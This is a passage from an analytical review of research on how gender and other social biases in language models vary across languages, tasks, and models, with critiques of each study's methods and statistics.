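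Zhao and colleagues suggest that the target language causes this pattern. However, they downloaded the embeddings aligned to English and made the other alignments themselves. They say they used the same settings, but every increase in the table comes from the downloaded files and every decrease from their own. A pure rotation would not change any similarity within a language, so the alignment must also have distorted the embeddings somewhat. When they aligned English to Turkish, the English bias score fell to 0.059, but part of that drop may be due to damage to the embedding, because the aligned words matched their correct translations only 53 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the other targets.

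### Multilingual models and models for one language

Replacing a single-language model with a multilingual one can also change the result, as it did in the Thai flower and insect test. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that multilingual models often weakened the association between flowers and pleasant words, and sometimes reversed it. Since flowers and insects are not social groups, a low gender score from a multilingual model may reflect generally weaker associations rather than less prejudice.

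The choice of test items can hide a difference between German and multilingual models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) tested the same models on both translated and local items. They translated 45,540 pairs of English sentences into German and wrote 387 new pairs based on experiences that 103 queer German speakers reported. Each pair contains a hostile sentence about queer people, such as "Gay men are weak", and the same sentence about straight or cisgender people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the sentence about queer people as more likely.

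| Model | Translated pairs | Pairs based on German speakers' experiences |
|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 58.4% | 56.3% |
| Average of eight models | 49.3% | 56.3% |

The German and multilingual BERT models look almost equally biased on the translated pairs, but the German model scores 27 points higher on the local pairs. Morch and Braun suggest that the German model has absorbed German stereotypes more strongly, and that translated sentences lack the phrases in which those stereotypes normally appear.

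Non-binary people also appear more often in the local data (26 percent) than in the translated data (4 percent). That difference can't explain the whole rise for German BERT, because its score also rose within single groups, from 40 to 97 percent for lesbians and from 48 to 80 percent for bisexual people. The multilingual model's score rose from 50 to 82 percent for lesbians but fell from 63 to 15 percent for gay men. All eight models are small and old by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

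### How much of a bias languages share inside a model

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for shared biases in the neurons of three models. A neuron is a single unit of the network whose activity varies with the input. They gave each model sentences with a missing word, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of the more stereotyped answer (*women*) and the less stereotyped one (*men*). They then raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and calculated how much that neuron widened the gap between the two probabilities.

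Of the 500 neurons with the largest effect in each language, English and Chinese shared 31 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 21 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 17 percent in Olmo-3-7B. Chinese and Filipino shared 12 percent in Llama and 7 percent in Olmo.

Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the neurons selected for each language are largely distinct, but the sets overlap far more than they would by chance. English and Chinese shared 153 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would usually share one or none. Even if every selected neuron came from the top two layers, where most of them lie, chance would produce an overlap of only about nine. The result therefore supports some sharing of bias between languages, though some biases may be specific to one language.

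They attribute the low Filipino overlap to the small amount of Filipino in the training data. Another possible reason is that their Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while those for the other languages also covered biases involving, for example, age and religion. Different kinds of bias can involve different neurons, so the comparison should be repeated with only gender and sexuality in all four languages.

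Switching off the identified neurons reduced bias. In Llama, the bias score on a question-answering test fell from 0.47 to 0.07. But accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, from 53 to 43 percent, so some of these neurons do more than produce stereotypes.

Programs that rate text as positive or negative also provide evidence that bias can move between languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* found that programs trained on English reviews and then used in another language were usually more biased than those trained on reviews in that language.

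### Comparing models with people

If a model carries English associations into Korean, its answers may fit Americans better than Koreans. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, compared six models with people in countries where the tested languages are spoken. They told each model that it had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked it to rate the candidate on a 100-statement personality questionnaire. Each model answered 400 times for a man and 400 times for a woman in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

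The main results concern emotionality, which in this questionnaire covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The table gives d, which is the average rating for women minus the average for men, divided by the spread of the ratings. The human figures come from an earlier study in which people in 48 countries described themselves.

| Gender gap in emotionality (d) | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
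|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (US, Korea, Japan, Hong Kong) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Average of these three models | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

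In Choi and colleagues' study, Claude and GPT scored two to five times the human figure when prompted in the other languages, while Gemini scored only 1.2 to 1.6 times the human figure. The paper reports the two-to-five range for models made mainly for English, but Gemini falls below it.

They call this pattern amplification, but the three American models' average gap was 1.35 in English and smaller, between 1.20 and 1.29, in the other languages. The ratio of model to human scores rises mainly because the human figure falls. A model that scored 1 in every language would be at the human level in English and 2.4 times the human level in Korean. Claude's Korean score is an exception, since it is also much higher than Claude's English score. Overall, the results fit a model that applies similar stereotypes in every language better than one that becomes more stereotyped in Asian languages.

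Dividing the gap in each language by the human figure can therefore reverse the ranking of languages. Gemini's gap is largest in English, followed by Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but this order is reversed when the gaps are expressed as multiples of the human figure. GPT-5.2 also has its largest gap in English but is closest to the human figure there.

The choice of model affects the gap much more than the choice of language. Claude averages 1.69 across the four languages and HyperCLOVA X averages 0.12, while the averages for each language across the six models range only from 0.71 to 0.84. The low scores of the three East Asian models may partly result from the test's design. The researchers changed which number meant "strongly agree" from run to run to stop models from relying on habits. A model that sometimes misapplied the numbering would give noisier answers, which would lower d.

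The spread used to calculate d also means something different for people and models. Suppose women average 3.7 and men 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.4. If one model's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same difference gives a d of 2. A model can therefore have a larger d than people just because its answers vary less. Reporting the difference in points on the questionnaire would avoid this problem.

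Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing ratings of a stranger with people's descriptions of themselves. A fairer baseline would be ratings of a newly hired candidate by people in each country who know only the candidate's sex. Samples from several English-speaking countries and from mainland China would also help, because the Chinese prompts used simplified characters while the human figure came from Hong Kong.

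They also suggest that the models didn't stereotype less when told that the candidate had been hired, although people often do. But every prompt included that information, so the study can't show whether it had any effect.

A model can match the human average without matching people on each trait. Syn-Pro's Japanese score of 0.54 is close to the human 0.47, but its gender gap is larger than the human gap in sentimentality (0.63 compared with 0.39) and slightly reversed in anxiety (−0.04 compared with 0.14). The statements with the largest gender gaps also changed with the language. Claude's ranking of the 16 emotionality statements by gender gap was similar in English and Japanese (rank correlation 0.83) but not in English and Korean (0.26). Two languages can therefore have similar total scores even though the model attributes different traits to women in each.

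### Children's stories and grammatical gender

Questionnaire answers are only numbers, so the grammar of the answer can't affect them, but it can affect a story. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for bedtime stories in eight languages. The prompts combined 27 nationalities, six religious categories, two social classes, three descriptions of the parent and three of the child. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 349,920.

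Another model listed the adjectives that described each main character. The researchers then measured how much the adjectives in stories for boys differed from those in stories for girls, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each group's word proportions with the average of the two groups:

divergence = ½ × sum of b × ln(b / m) + ½ × sum of g × ln(g / m)

where b and g are a word's shares in stories for boys and girls, m is the average of b and g, and each sum runs over all the adjectives. If 60 percent of the adjectives for girls are *kind* and 40 percent *brave*, and the proportions are reversed for boys, the divergence is 0.02. If the two groups share no adjectives, it is 0.69.

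In Llama-3.1-8B, the median divergence was higher in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In Qwen-3-8B, the two groups of languages had similar values. Grammatical gender could raise the divergence directly if the analysis counted Spanish *curioso* and *curiosa* ("curious") as different adjectives, but we would then expect the same effect in Qwen, whose stories went through the same analysis.

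The contrast between the models is evidence against a simple rule that grammatical gender makes generated text more stereotyped. The difference in Llama is also weak evidence for an effect of grammar, because it compares only three languages with four. Even if all three had higher values than the other four, chance alone would produce that order one time in 35.

Qwen's gender associations were much the same in most languages, while Llama's English associations had little in common with those in several other languages and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. Still, in every language, both models used words about warmth and relationships more often in stories for girls.

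### How the task changes the order of languages

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between languages stays the same when the task changes. They collected 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations from 12 models in English and Chinese, and nine of the models also answered in French. The models either chose a gendered word to complete a sentence about an occupation or wrote a story or news article about someone in that job.

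The stereotype score is the share of people with the expected gender minus the share with the opposite gender. If 40 of 50 nurses are women and 10 are men, the score is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. In English, models scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on sentence completion, between 0.1 and 0.4 on stories and close to zero on news. In Chinese, the scores for all three tasks overlapped and mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.7. A researcher who used sentence completion would probably conclude that the models are more biased in English, while one who used news articles would conclude the opposite.

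In French, the tasks differed more in the overall share of women than in stereotyping. The stories were mostly about men, while the news articles and completed sentences were more often about women than men. In statistical tests, the effect of the task depended on the language, even when the researchers used only the nine models available in all three languages.

A stereotype score near zero doesn't mean that the English news articles were neutral. Women outnumbered men by more than 60 percentage points in them. Eight of the occupations are stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male, so if women led by 60 points in every occupation, the average score would be

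(8 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.6) / 18 ≈ −0.07

The models may have avoided the stereotype of the male surgeon by making almost everyone a woman. The stereotype score can't distinguish this from matching the real proportions or choosing men and women equally often.

Changing the task also changed which languages showed the most bias in a single model. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. They used machine translations of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. GPT-4 showed more bias in Arabic and Spanish than in English and Chinese. Liang and Mahmoud also asked the model to match words with members of two groups, for example *wedding* or *office* with *Julia* or *Ben*. On this test, bias scores were high in English and low in Chinese and French.

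The differences on BBQ are uncertain. When the question contained enough information to answer it, the gender score was 0.60 in Arabic and 0.53 in English. The score is twice the share of stereotyped answers minus one, so 80 percent of answers were stereotyped in Arabic and 76.5 percent in English. Liang and Mahmoud used only the first 100 questions for each kind of bias, so a gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be chance.

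The BBQ scores may also reflect the choice of questions more than the model's bias. In Arabic, GPT-4 answered 97 percent of the nationality questions correctly, yet its bias score was at least 0.50. If the stereotyped answer had been correct for half the questions, a model with this accuracy couldn't have scored above 0.06. The stereotyped answer was probably correct for most of the sampled questions, so GPT-4 received a high bias score for answering correctly. Supporting the finding that bias is greater in Arabic and Spanish therefore requires a balanced set of questions.

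### The language of the prompt and the language of the answer

A user can ask a question in one language and request the answer in another, so either language might change the bias. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, kept the prompt in English and changed only the language of the answer. They asked GPT-5-mini to write short persuasive messages in 16 languages to a man or a woman, such as a request to "my female coworker" to swap lunch shifts.

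GPT-4o then compared the two messages in each pair on 19 features, such as warmth, directness and appeals to logic, using a scale from −3 to 3. The gender gap is the sum of the 19 average differences, ignoring their direction. If messages to women were 0.5 points warmer and 0.3 points less direct, these two features would add 0.8 to the gap.

The differences were similar in direction in every language, with messages to women warmer and more focused on relationships, and messages to men more direct and focused on goals. The gap in Chinese was significantly larger than in every other language except English. Pauli and colleagues found no correlation between the gap and gender inequality in the countries where the languages are spoken. But with 15 languages, only a correlation above about 0.5 would have been significant, and keeping the prompt in English may have made the answers more alike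 across languages.

The judge's assessments could also depend on the language of the messages. When the researchers translated the messages into English and had them judged again, most of the gaps changed by less than 15 percent, but the Vietnamese gap changed by about half. They also replaced gendered words in some English messages to check that the assessments didn't depend on those words alone, and the results hardly changed.

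That check would be harder in a language with grammatical gender. Feng and colleagues deleted names and gendered words from stories and news articles and tested whether a program could still tell if the main character was a woman or a man. A score of 0.5 meant guessing, and 1 meant perfect separation. The program's score fell from nearly 1 to 0.63–0.77 in English and 0.65–0.67 in Chinese, but only to 0.96–0.99 in French, probably because French adjectives and participles still revealed the person's gender. A judge of French text will therefore often know whether it describes a woman or a man, and could apply its own stereotypes.

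Choi and colleagues used prompts in four languages, but the answers were only numbers. To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the answer's, researchers could take two languages and test all four combinations of prompt and answer language. The figures below are invented.

| Gender gap | English answer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Chinese prompt | 1.1 | 1.5 |

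In this example, switching the answer to Chinese adds 0.4 whichever language the prompt is in, while switching the prompt to Chinese adds only 0.1. The difference would come mainly from how the model writes Chinese rather than from how it responds to a Chinese-speaking user. A study that changed both languages at once would find a difference of 0.5 but couldn't separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the answer's.

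### English and Chinese in six comparisons

English and Chinese appear in all these studies of generated answers, so comparing them best shows how a ranking depends on the test. The table compares the two languages' gender scores where the studies report them clearly enough.

| Test | Model | Language with the larger gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Personality ratings | GPT-5.2 | English |
| Personality ratings | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nearly equal |
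| Personality ratings divided by the human figure | All three of these models | Chinese |
| Sentence completion about occupations | 12 models | English for most |
| News articles about occupations | 12 models | Chinese |
| Persuasive messages | GPT-5-mini | No significant difference |

The police dispatch audit also found the larger gender score in Mandarin. These tests measure different things, so their results don't contradict one another. A model can describe women as more emotional in English and still follow stereotypes about occupations more closely in Chinese news articles. None of the tests supports a general claim that current models are more gender-biased in one language than in the other.

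The results also depend on the version of the model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Choi and colleagues tested in January 2026, are among the newest models in these studies. Their makers have since released newer models, which could have different gaps between languages. Models from the same period already rank the languages differently, so a newer one may not keep the same order.

### Refusals and unusable answers

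A bias score covers only usable answers. If a model refuses more often in one language, or when a prompt mentions women, the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample.

Pauli and colleagues also asked 13 models for political arguments in English, aimed at a male or female audience. Ten models almost never refused, but the other three often did.

| Model | Refusals, female audience | Refusals, male audience |
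|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |

The researchers left these three models out of the analysis of arguments. That was reasonable, since few complete pairs remained, but GPT-5's refusal rate itself differed by the audience's gender. With 150 requests for each audience, a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The same models answered every request for a personal message, so the refusal rate depends on the task as well as the model.

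Answers can also fail because a model writes a language badly. Ouyang and colleagues used a language identification program to remove stories that were not clearly in the requested language. At least 92 percent of stories passed in seven of the eight languages. In Swahili, only 58 percent passed for Qwen-3-8B, 31 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 59 percent for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. (The paper's text describes the two larger models as maintaining high quality in every language, which these figures contradict for Swahili.)

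Losing this many stories can raise the measured bias. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 14,580 Swahili stories, of which about 4,600 remained. With fewer stories, rare adjectives are more likely to appear only for boys or only for girls by chance, which raises the divergence. To correct for this, researchers could draw the same number of stories in each language, shuffle the labels "boy" and "girl", and calculate the divergence again. Any divergence after shuffling comes from chance, and they could compare it with the original score.

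When a model refuses some requests, the fairest comparison uses only those it answered in every language and for every group. The study should also report how many requests this removes, because the model may refuse the requests most likely to reveal a bias.

### Whether training against bias works better in English

Choi and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for their results: companies do most of their training on human preferences in English. If this training reduced stereotypes mainly in English, we would expect English to have the lowest scores, but in their data it has the highest average for the three American models. English also had one of the larger gaps in the study of persuasive messages. It had low stereotype scores in the news articles of Feng and colleagues, but those articles also overrepresented women, so the training may have changed the direction of the bias in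 some occupations instead of removing it.

These comparisons can't settle the question because they show only the finished models. The models might have started with much stronger stereotypes in English and improved the most in that language. Researchers need to test the same model before and after this training. Companies that publish their models often release both versions, as Meta did with Llama-3.1-8B.

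Suppose training lowers a model's bias score from 0.40 to 0.10 in English and from 0.40 to 0.30 in Korean. The training worked better in English. If it instead lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.30 in English and from 0.40 to 0.10 in Korean, the reduction is the same in both languages, even though the English score is still higher.

The test would have to work on both versions of the model. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may not complete a questionnaire, so researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to paired sentences, as Morch and Braun did. Using both translated and local sentences would also show whether the training reduced local stereotypes or only the ones that English-speaking developers had thought to include.
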